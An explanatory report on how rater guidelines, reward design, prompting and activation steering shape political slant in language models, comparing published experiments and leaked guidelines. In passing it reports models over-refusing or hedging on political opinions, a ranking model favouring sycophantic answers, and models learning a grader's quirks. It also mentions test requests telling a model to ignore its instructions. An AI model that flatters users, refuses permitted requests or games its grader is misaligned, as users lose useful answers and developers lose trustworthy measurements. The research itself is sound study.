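*Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a later study, measured the divide by party. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent, using the same guidelines, labelled each of 3,750 YouTube comments as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant towards LGBTQ+ people. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 on each group's labels and had each copy label new comments. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

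| Pair | Agreement between raters | Agreement between models trained on their labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Republicans and Independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

The divide is modest, but the models learned it. It is hard to say how much of the disagreement is political, because no two raters from the same group labelled the same comment. Some of it may come from ambiguous wording. One commenter wrote that a story showed "how messed up the treatment is for Trans people", where "treatment" could mean how others behave towards trans people or the medical care they receive. The Republican rater called the comment negative and the other two called it positive.

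The divide between conservative and liberal raters also depends on what they are judging. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers 27.9 percent more sensitive and 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Political leaning made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness.

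Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored about 5 percentage points higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' ratings. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so the result partly depends on how that model rates emotional awareness.

### Choosing a definition matters more than explaining it at length

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested how much the guideline affects ratings. They asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave different people different definitions. For "linguistic bias", the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Longer versions of the definitions, with more explanation and examples, made little difference. Adding advice to an instruction such as "penalise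 biased language" will therefore not fix much unless the developer also decides which kind of bias to penalise.

The raters' own politics moved the averages by less than 0.10 points. This may not contradict the party divide in *Hope vs. Hate*, because the articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. A rater who was harsh on the other side's articles and lenient on their own side's could still have an ordinary average.

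People who had the same definition also agreed much more about political bias than about linguistic bias, with scores of 0.56 and 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa. Raters seem to recognise a politically slanted article more reliably than slanted wording. Wessel and colleagues gave the same task to four language models. When the definition changed, the models' ratings mostly shifted between 1.3 and 4 times as far as people's. A vague guideline is therefore likely to cause even more trouble when the grader is a language model.

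Experienced annotators also disagree about which words are biased. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers who had done such work before marked biased words in news statements, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.47. In a sentence about the movement against abortion, only one of them marked "on abortion rights", a contested term because opponents of abortion deny that there is such a right. After discussion, the three dropped that phrase and settled on "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling", which are colourful but not contested.

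### What OpenAI and xAI told their raters

OpenAI's instructions to its reviewers date from July 2022. The company updated them that December, according to *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023), and published part of them in February 2023. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) says that reviewers should not favour any political group and that any bias that emerges anyway is a bug.

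The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* gives practical advice. On a controversial topic, the model should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements. If a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, it should write one without qualifiers. It should not side with a party or judge a group as good or bad. Where possible, it should break down "politically-loaded questions into simpler informational questions".

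That last instruction helps with loaded premises, but neither it nor the Model Spec's later guidance on such premises settles whether an answer should use the term "death tax".

Other parts leave more to the reviewer's judgment. The section on "culture war" topics lists abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights, then adds "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle". Reviewers might disagree about whether this includes immigration or whether immigration is an economic topic. The model may refuse to argue for "inflammatory or dangerous" ideas, with genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks as examples. A reviewer who reads an argument for armed resistance to an occupation has to decide whether the resistance is terrorism, which is what the two sides dispute. Read literally, the rule against judging groups would protect the Ku Klux Klan from judgment.

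In 2024 OpenAI said it intended to use the Model Spec as guidelines for the people who work on its preference training. Raters have therefore probably been asked to follow the Model Spec's later rule against "subjective terms", and to do so they have to recognise such terms, which is difficult.

xAI's instructions were more openly partisan. Business Insider reported in February 2025 on the onboarding documents for the company's "AI tutors", who rate and write answers for Grok. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, summarises the report. Tutors had to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it was to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not.

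The quoted xAI instructions don't define "woke ideology" or "cancel culture", so one tutor could flag a mention of "systemic discrimination" that another might pass. Vendors face the same uncertainty under the American executive order. Both of xAI's terms also describe faults that conservatives find in progressives, so a tutor who looks only for these will miss conservative slant.

The warning about both sides is a sensible rule against false balance on factual questions, but it needs a test for when a side has no merit. Without one, each tutor will apply the warning to the opinions they find absurd.

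### Apple's changing definition of intolerance

Apple's guidelines are the best documented of the later leaks. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a 170-page version from January 2025. Raters scored each answer on criteria including truthfulness and harmfulness, then compared pairs of answers. A harmful answer failed even if it was accurate. One category of harm, "Intolerant", covered hate speech, discrimination, prejudice, bigotry and bias, so a rater could fail an accurate sentence about crime rates in different groups.

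Politico later compared the version that Apple's subcontractor Transperfect had used since 2024 with one from March 2025. The older version defined intolerance as involving "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality", according to MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025). This is capture by definition, because someone who opposes diversity programmes because they want employers to ignore race is reluctant to embrace "diversity" in one sense, and a rater could mark that opinion as harmful. xAI's instruction about woke ideology has the same flaw in the opposite direction.

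In March 2025 Apple removed the passage on intolerance and a mention of systemic racism, kept discrimination as a harm, and listed DEI as controversial. It also added vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics, as 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* reports. Apple called claims that its approach had shifted "completely false". AppleInsider considers the changes a routine update and explains that raters should expect more care, context and evidence on controversial topics. That is reasonable for Taiwan's status, but listing vaccines alongside it could lead a rater to want two sides on whether vaccines cause autism, which is a settled question.

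Apple gives better advice on one example, in which a user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical". In its old guidelines, Apple called the question possible discrimination. In the new ones, it tells raters to scrutinise "radical" because the word can sound inflammatory and because it stereotypes a whole group. Raters can apply the same reasoning to a question about radical Democrats.

Apple had earlier tried to keep its voice assistant, Siri, from saying the word "feminism" at all. Under 2018 guidelines described in a Guardian report excerpted by MacSurfer, Siri would support "equality" but never say "feminism", even if a user asked about it directly. "Equality" is also a disputed word, and the user got no answer.

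### How editors handle the same words

In 2013, the Associated Press banned "illegal immigrant" except in quotations. In the same entry, it rejected "undocumented" as a label for people, so neither side got its preferred term. It also asked writers to specify, where possible, how someone had entered the country illegally. An annotator can check whether an answer follows rules like these without deciding whether immigration is good for the country.

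Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, journalists should not use "terrorist" without attribution and should prefer specific words such as "bomber", "gunman" or "kidnapper". After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, British ministers criticised the BBC for calling Hamas members "militants". The neutral substitute had become contested too. Later that month the BBC stopped using it as the default and instead said that the British government and others had banned Hamas as a terrorist organisation.

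Wikipedia's list of words to watch includes labels such as "terrorist", "freedom fighter", "cult" and "extremist". Under this guidance, editors should avoid such labels unless reliable sources widely use them for the subject, and should then attribute them. No word is forbidden, which helps prevent editors from mechanically deleting accurate terms. The guidance has the same weakness as OpenAI's rules, which is that people disagree about which sources are reliable.

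Attribution can also be slanted if writers apply it to only one side's terms. For example, an answer might refer to "what Republicans call the death tax" but use "gun safety" without attributing that term to Democrats.

### A guideline that raters can apply

A guideline for contested terms could combine these editorial rules with what the rating studies found. The last column shows how well the evidence supports each step.

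| Step | What to do | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe | Prefer the act or legal status to a label for the person | Editorial practice at the AP |
| Attribute | Accept a contested label in a quotation or next to the name of whoever uses it | Editorial practice at the BBC and Wikipedia |
| List | Keep a list of rival terms, with a date and country for each entry | Editorial practice |
| Swap | Before marking a phrase down, check that the other side's equivalent would lose the same marks | Used on reward models, apparently untested on human raters |
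| Separate | Give wording and accuracy their own scores | Indirect evidence from Wessel and colleagues |
| Recruit | Have people from each side rate the same answers | Evidence of party differences in *Hope vs. Hate* |
| Keep | Store every rating, not only the majority's | An experiment by Ali and colleagues, but on toxicity |

The list needs dates because the political associations of words change, and countries because a term can be partisan in one place and ordinary in another. Apple's raters already do something similar with everyday vocabulary when they count "soccer" as a mistake in an answer for a British user. Frequent updates are also practical. Transperfect said it had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines in a year.

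Separate scores for accuracy and wording show the developer what went wrong. A single low score could result from a false claim or a loaded label. A reward model trained on such scores might teach the AI to avoid the whole subject.

Recruiting more raters doesn't help if they all come from the same pool. Suppose 70 percent of a developer's raters lean left, and raters always choose their own side's word. With one rater per answer, the left's word wins 70 percent of the time. With a majority vote, it wins 78 percent of the time with three raters and 90 percent with nine. Equal numbers from each side would produce a tie, from which the developer could see that the word is contested. Even a small imbalance matters, because preference training can exaggerate it.

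Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) require its search raters to represent people in their locale. This is a good rule for spelling and customs, but Republicans and Democrats share a locale, so one rater can't represent both.

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of keeping disagreement in the data by training models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways. Toxicity fell by 0.242 points with every rating included, 0.229 with averaged ratings, 0.158 with the majority's rating and 0.039 with only unanimous ratings. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of answers, so the unanimous set was much smaller, which probably explains part of its poor result. But the averaged set worked much better than the majority set, even though both had one label per answer. It is unknown whether the same would happen with political wording.

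Some disagreement among annotators is only carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express a real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment about harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer can look for inconsistent raters by asking some questions twice. It should then check that removing them hasn't left one side with fewer raters than the other, because that would undo the balanced recruitment.

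### Rewriting a poor instruction

Raters will interpret the instruction "Penalise harmful rhetoric about immigrants" differently. One will mark down only insults, while another will mark down any argument for deportation. "Immigrants" could mean everyone born abroad or only people without legal status, and "rhetoric" suggests that the speaker is insincere. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, and they disagreed most about those in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Political arguments are likely to fall there, so the instruction is least helpful for the prompts on which raters most need guidance.

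A testable version could read as follows:

1. **Wording.** Count one fault for each phrase in the answer's own voice that uses a contested label from the current list, whichever side it belongs to. Also count each insult to a group and each call for violence.
2. **Accuracy.** In a separate score, count one fault for each factual claim that good evidence contradicts.
3. **Opinions.** Do not count a fault because an answer supports more or less immigration, or because it reports an argument and says who makes it.
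4. **Check.** Copy out every phrase you counted under wording. Replace it with the other side's equivalent and confirm that you would count that too.

Now suppose a user asks what would happen if a state gave driving licences to people without legal status. Here are two invented answers:

- **Answer A:** "People living here without legal permission could drive lawfully. Opponents say this rewards breaking the law. Immigrants commit more crime than people born here, so police would be busier."
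- **Answer B:** "Undocumented people could drive to work lawfully. They would have to pass a test and could buy insurance. Anti-immigrant groups oppose the plan."

| Instruction | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, read broadly | Marked down for the opponents' argument and the crime claim | Passes |
| Original, read narrowly | Passes | Passes |
| Rewritten, wording | No faults | Two faults, "undocumented people" and "anti-immigrant groups" |
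| Rewritten, accuracy | One fault, the crime claim | No faults |

Under the original instruction, raters would either penalize A for reporting an argument or miss the faults in both answers. Under the rewritten one, they can distinguish A's false claim from B's loaded labels. This assumes that the list includes both of B's labels, paired with "illegal immigrants" and "open-borders groups". A rater who would count "open-borders groups" but not "anti-immigrant groups" fails the check in the last step.

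Neither score reflects that B omits the opponents' reasons, so raters need a separate question about missing arguments. They also need an exception for requests for campaign speeches, because a campaign speech can reasonably use the campaigner's own terms.

The developer should try the draft on a small set of answers before finalizing it. Amayuelas and colleagues tried theirs on 12 passages, and their two English-speaking raters then reached a kappa of 0.60 when scoring the stance of 95 others. They had no comparison group, so the trial run may not explain that agreement. A better test would give the same 200 answers to liberal and conservative raters, with half of each group using the original instruction and half using the rewritten one. If the rewrite works, liberal and conservative raters who use it should agree more often than those who use the original, and they should copy out mostly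 the same phrases.

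## Which training and prompting methods reduce slant?

Good guidelines give a developer better ratings, but the developer still has to change what the model writes. The easiest way is to add a few lines to the prompt. Methods that take more work change the text the model trains on, the reward used in training, or the numbers inside the model as it writes. Most of the experiments used small open models and American topics, and most used another language model to score the results.

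### Instructions in the prompt

Anthropic uses the system prompt to tell Claude to be even-handed, and reports that this can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, tested that prompt on Claude Opus 4.7 with 1,000 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for the same thing about a left-coded subject and a right-coded one, such as Planned Parenthood and the National Rifle Association. GPT-5.5 graded the answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency is how similarly the model treats the two subjects in tone, framing and scrutiny. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is how fully each answer does what the request asked.

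With the system prompt, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. Many answers went from fully to partly helpful. Whether that is a loss depends on the request. An answer that mentions the other side may be better for someone who types "Tell me how bad capitalism is", but not for someone preparing for a debate.

When Stray and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to give balanced answers, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval fell from 0.12 to 0.01. Conservatives' approval rose by 0.08, while liberals' fell by 0.03. Participants praised the balanced answers less often for clarity and conciseness. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's neutral instruction also reduced the slant that readers saw, so prompting is supported by evidence from human readers, which most of the training methods lack.

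A prompt can also reduce slant that the user asks for. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, 2026), five small open models summarised 100 videos of congressional proceedings from their transcripts. Some requests contained loaded phrases like "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values". A larger model scored the summaries for neutrality from 1 to 5. The average was 4.24 for neutral requests and 1.72 for loaded ones. The average for loaded requests rose to 4.16 when a prompt told the models to identify the policy, list the arguments for and against it, and drop the ideological framing.

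Other test requests told the model to ignore its instructions and write a partisan summary. Having the model criticise and rewrite its own draft raised the average score from 2.47 to 4.49, but this takes three rounds of writing instead of one. No people rated the summaries. The method also overrides users who have a good reason to want a conservative or liberal reading of a debate.

A system prompt works only where someone includes it. Anthropic adds its prompt in its own app, but a company that builds on the raw model has to write its own. These experiments tested only single requests or a fixed rewriting routine, and an instruction may have less effect after 50 turns of conversation.

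### Rewriting loaded text before training

A developer can have a model find and replace loaded phrases in the training text. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) tested this on news articles with GPT-4o Mini. The best of three prompts removed all the biased language from 44.8 percent of the extremely biased paragraphs. The prompt with instructions to make the fewest changes kept the text closest to the original.

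*UnBias-Plus* (2026) describes a similar tool, built on fine-tuned Qwen models and tested on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples. The 8-billion-parameter version was better at leaving unbiased text alone and made up less content. The 4-billion-parameter version found more of the biased words and wrote better replacements. For training data, leaving unbiased text alone probably matters more, because most of the text is not slanted.

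Both tools edit text for readers. No published experiment seems to have trained one model on original political text and another on a neutral rewrite, then compared their answers. Reference answers would be the practical place to start, because only about 3,800 of the almost 145,000 in the OLMo 3 sample that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left or right.

Rewriting pretraining text is much more expensive and could backfire. A model trained on Republican speeches with "death tax" removed can't learn who uses the phrase or why others object to it. The rewriting model's own word choices would also spread into the training data. If it treats "undocumented migrants" as neutral, it will leave that phrase in place and may substitute it for "illegal immigrants".

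### Training on balanced answers

Panchagnula and colleagues also trained their five models with direct preference optimisation, using pairs of summaries in which the preferred one was neutral. On loaded requests without any protective prompt, the trained models averaged 3.98, slightly less neutral than the 4.16 that the untrained models averaged with the prompt. The prompt worked better for three models and training for two. Qwen3.5 scored lowest after training, at 3.08. Training does have the advantage of still applying when someone leaves out the prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on summaries also writes more balanced essays.

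Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, gave developers finer control over which answers a model learns from. They turned Claude's constitution into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them. One criterion measures how far an answer develops liberal arguments, and another does the same for conservative arguments, so a developer can tell an answer that makes both cases from one that makes neither. For each question, the researchers picked the candidate answer with the highest reward, which is a weighted sum of all the scores, and then fine-tuned the model on these answers.

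They did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, using 2,000 questions on 25 American topics for training and testing. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount moved all three models to the right. The shift also appeared on topics left out of training.

The method can also push a model past neutral. Depending on the weights, it made Gemma and Qwen at least as liberal as the most liberal existing model in the comparison, or at least as conservative as the most conservative one. A developer correcting a left lean could easily produce a right lean, and would need a reliable test to know when to stop. The test here was GPT-5.6 Luna's judgment of whether liberal or conservative Americans would like an answer more.

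Changing the political weights barely affected how harmful the answers were. Scores for knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some trained models scored below the originals. But raising the reward for helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially a Gemma model with a strong conservative weighting. Developers should therefore repeat the political tests even after changes that seem unrelated to politics.

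### Training on paired questions

The most direct way to stop a contested term from changing an answer would be to ask a model the same question with each side's term and penalise any difference between the answers. Demir and colleagues worked on this problem for words about race and gender. The closest political experiment is the Center for AI Safety team's consistency training, which pairs opposing subjects and positions rather than rival terms.

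The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 requests. Half were open questions such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. Acting as grader, Gemini then placed Qwen's answer on a five-point scale between the two and scored its helpfulness. The reward multiplies the points for balance by the points for helpfulness:

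| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The other half asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and rewarded the model only for helpfulness. According to the researchers, training only for balance would teach the model to hedge, and training only for helpfulness would teach it to adopt whatever slant the request invited. A balance score can be misleading by itself. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had the highest sentiment consistency of the Claude models they tested, 48.6 percent, but a helpfulness score of only 24.4 percent.

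After training, Qwen's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, both higher than the scores of any commercial model tested. On Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, which uses different requests, its even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent and its refusals fell from 4 percent to zero.

Two other tests measured things the training hadn't directly rewarded. In one, Qwen chose between American policies, and its choices placed it on a scale where leading Democrats score around −10 and leading Republicans around +10. Its score moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so it still leaned left. The other test inferred how the model trades off the lives of people with different politics. The typical ratio between the value it gave a political group and the value it gave moderates fell from about 28:1 to about 5:1.

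This is the best evidence that training can reduce slant beyond the exact task it uses. The gain held for all five ways of phrasing the requests, though it held least well for requests for evidence, where sentiment consistency reached only 52.2 percent. It is less clear whether the gain extends to new topics, because the training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which probably covers many of the test subjects, such as socialism and gun control. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only single questions about American and Western politics.

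The reward also has no separate score for accuracy. On a factual question, the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer can be wrong. The grader's instructions list false balance as a fault, which may help, but a high helpfulness score on political requests doesn't show that the answers are true.

Contested labels are one of the 38 kinds of slant in those instructions, with "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" as an example. The headline scores combine all 38, so they don't show whether Qwen's vocabulary changed. A model could improve its score by spreading its caveats more evenly while still using the same labels.

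### Rewarding written principles

In constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers using a written principle, and its choices train a reward model. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to train Claude to show written traits, including some about political fairness. Its post on political bias doesn't compare Claude with a version trained without those traits, so their effect is unknown.

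A 2023 experiment gives a better comparison. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They grouped people who voted alike, then scored each proposal by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it. With two groups, a proposal that 90 percent of each group supported would score 0.81, while one that 99 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other supported would score 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72.

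Researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on them showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge.

The political lean of the public's model did not measurably change. Huang and colleagues compared both models' answers with surveys of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Both models were closer to some groups than others, in about the same pattern. But the public's model matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points less well, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. It was sometimes more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it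 explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The selection rule may explain why the lean stayed the same. It favoured principles that both groups liked, such as being "as unbiased and objective as possible", and left out divisive ones. People with opposing politics can all endorse being "unbiased" because the principle doesn't define the word, which leaves the model that compares the answers to interpret it.

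A model can also apply a written principle in the wrong direction. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, but when Gaebler and colleagues had Gemma use it to rank answers, the rankings slightly favoured sycophantic answers. Because sycophancy had its own criterion, the researchers could see this and add a penalty. With the penalty, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it, even for kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

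Another of their experiments suggests a way to keep a preference for one side's labels out of the reward. They added gender stereotypes to preference data about job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained models. Rewards built from the written criteria passed on much less of it, because the relevant criterion recorded whether men and women were treated differently but not which of them benefited. A criterion could similarly count contested labels without recording which side uses them. A reward based on it could discourage all such labels but would have difficulty learning to prefer one side's. This would work only if the grader recognises both sides' labels equally well.

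### How a model learns its grader's idea of neutral

Training pushes a model towards whatever its grader scores highly. Suppose the grader for consistency training rates an answer with "undocumented migrants" as balanced and an otherwise identical answer with "illegal immigrants" as slightly right-leaning. If both are informative, the first gets 12 points and the second 6. The model learns to write "undocumented migrants", and its neutrality score rises. The neutrality score can't be used to detect this capture because the same judgment produces both the reward and the score.

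A common training algorithm can make even a tiny preference matter. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the consistency training used, has the model write several answers to the same question and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If half the answers get rewards of 12 and half get 6, the average is 9, the standard deviation is 3, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the rewards are 12 and 11.9, the advantages are still +1 and −1. So when answers differ only in a label, a grader that scores one label slightly higher affects training as much as one that scores it much higher. Real answers differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect, but if the grader consistently scores one label higher, the effect can add up over thousands of questions.

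The example answers that a grader uses can also move the midpoint. If 0 is neutral, a left-wing example at −4 and a right-wing one at +2 put the midpoint at −1, so the model earns the highest reward for leaning slightly left. The Center for AI Safety team checked for this problem before choosing a model to write the examples. In 55.4 percent of GPT-5.5's pairs, the left-wing and right-wing answers were too similar to use. In 1.9 percent, the supposedly right-wing answer was a refusal or leaned left. Nearly all of Gemini's pairs were usable, but the team concedes that the trained model would learn to treat any imbalance in them as neutral.

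Using a different grader for the final test is a partial safeguard. Qwen's sentiment consistency improved by 39 points as scored by Gemini, its training grader, 41 by GPT-5.5, 37 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 by DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Qwen didn't just learn Gemini's quirks. But all four graders are language models, and they may treat the same contested terms as neutral. Running the swap test on the grader before training would catch preferences for known labels. Having people from both sides rate the trained model's answers could catch preferences that the swap test misses.

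### Rewards that need approval from both sides

A reward can depend on human approval but prevent the larger side from outvoting the smaller one. Using Stray and colleagues' average ratings, suppose that 90 percent of a developer's raters are on the liberal side:

| GPT-5.4's answer | Average approval | Approval from the less satisfied side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal argument | 0.72 | 0.47 |
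| Default | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Training on average approval would favour the liberal argument. Training on the less satisfied side's approval would favour the balanced answer whatever the mix of raters, as long as each side has enough of them. Maximum equal approval would also favour the balanced answer here. Nobody seems to have trained a general chatbot on either of the last two rules, although Stray and colleagues' ratings could be a starting point.

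The closest system in use is Community Notes on X, which adds corrections and context to posts. X shows a note widely only if users who normally disagree rate it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a note, then using those predictions to reward a language model for writing notes with broad support.

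*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that partly resembles this proposal. Its writers include a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. In June 2026 the system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that users rated helpful, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely as other notes to be rated helpful.

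The training doesn't fully explain the notes' success, because the system also chooses posts that are likely to get a successful note, writes several drafts, filters out weak ones and deletes notes that are doing badly. The notes are short and mostly about facts, so their success is weak evidence of how well the training would work for essays on abortion. A note can also fail because one side refuses to accept a true correction, so a model that learned only from successful notes might learn to avoid such corrections.

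A related method rewards a model for including more views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to cover a list of perspectives on everyday social and moral situations without repeating itself. Before training, the model scored 16.6 out of 100 for coverage with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 with a prompt that asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 with the ordinary prompt. The method addresses omitted views, which word-based methods miss. But other models wrote most of the perspectives, which people then reviewed, and an answer can cover every view and still describe some of them in their opponents' terms.

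### Changing the model's internal activations

While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes these numbers directly and leaves the trained model as it was. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives a simple version for GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. The researchers recorded its activations for neutral and biased sentences and found the layers where a simple classifier could best tell the two apart. They then calculated

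v = average neutral activation − average biased activation

new activation = old activation + α × v

where α sets the strength. Whoever labels the sentences decides what v means. If the neutral examples say "undocumented" and the biased ones say "illegal", steering will push the model towards one side's word.

*Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) applies the idea to politics, using opposing pairs based on statements from the Political Compass Test. One version steers a single layer and another combines several. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) extends the method by aligning the political directions it finds in different languages, so that a correction can work across them. Both studies cover multilingual models, which is useful because Amayuelas and colleagues found that a model's neutral point shifts with the language of the prompt.

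Evaluation is a weak point of the political steering studies. *Bias Beyond Borders* measures the reduction in bias as the size of the lean before steering minus its size afterwards. A model that moved from −3 to +2 would score 3 − 2 = 1, an improvement, even though it now leans the other way. The study's quality score covers length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so it wouldn't detect lost accuracy. The steering studies also use the Political Compass Test both to find the steering direction and to measure the result. A change in those answers may not carry over to essays or ordinary questions.

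### Comparing the methods

Few of these experiments tested more than one language, and none shows that a reduction in slant lasts through a long political conversation. Average scores can also hide side effects that are worse for one side of an issue. Amayuelas and colleagues score refusals and hedging separately for requests on each side, so if a debiased model becomes more cautious, comparing the scores shows whether the added caution affects one side more.

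| Method | Main experiment | Before and after | Where else the gain held | Side effect or main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, 1,000 pairs of requests | Sentiment consistency 39.3% to 50.8% | Readers saw less slant with a different neutral prompt | Helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4% |
| Prompt for a two-sided answer | GPT-5.4, 20 American issues | Approval gap 0.12 to 0.01 | Only American issues tested | Less praise for clarity |
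| Rewriting text | GPT-4o Mini, news paragraphs | Removed all bias from 44.8% of the worst paragraphs | Effect on a trained model unknown | Can spread the rewriter's own terms |
| Preference training | Five small models, 100 transcripts | Neutrality 1.72 to 3.98 out of 5 | Only summaries tested | No better on average than a prompt |
| Reweighted criteria | Three open models, 2,000 questions | Lean moves in either direction | Topics left out of training | Can create a new lean |
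| Consistency training | Qwen3-14B, about 1,000 requests | Sentiment consistency 20.9% to 61.5% | Anthropic's test and three other graders | Depends on the grader's midpoint |
| Publicly written principles | Two Claude models, 1,002 participants | No measurable change in relative lean | Lower social bias in nine categories | More refusals to give political opinions |
| Approval from both sides | Community Notes writer on X | 52% of the notes rated helpful | Real posts on many topics | Success rate doesn't measure slant |
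| Reward for covering more views | Qwen2.5-3B, social and moral situations | Coverage 16.6 to 46.7 out of 100 | A separate test of pluralism | Doesn't measure slanted wording |
| Activation steering | Political Compass statements in several languages | Measured by the size of the lean | Ordinary political requests untested | Can reverse the lean and still score as a success |
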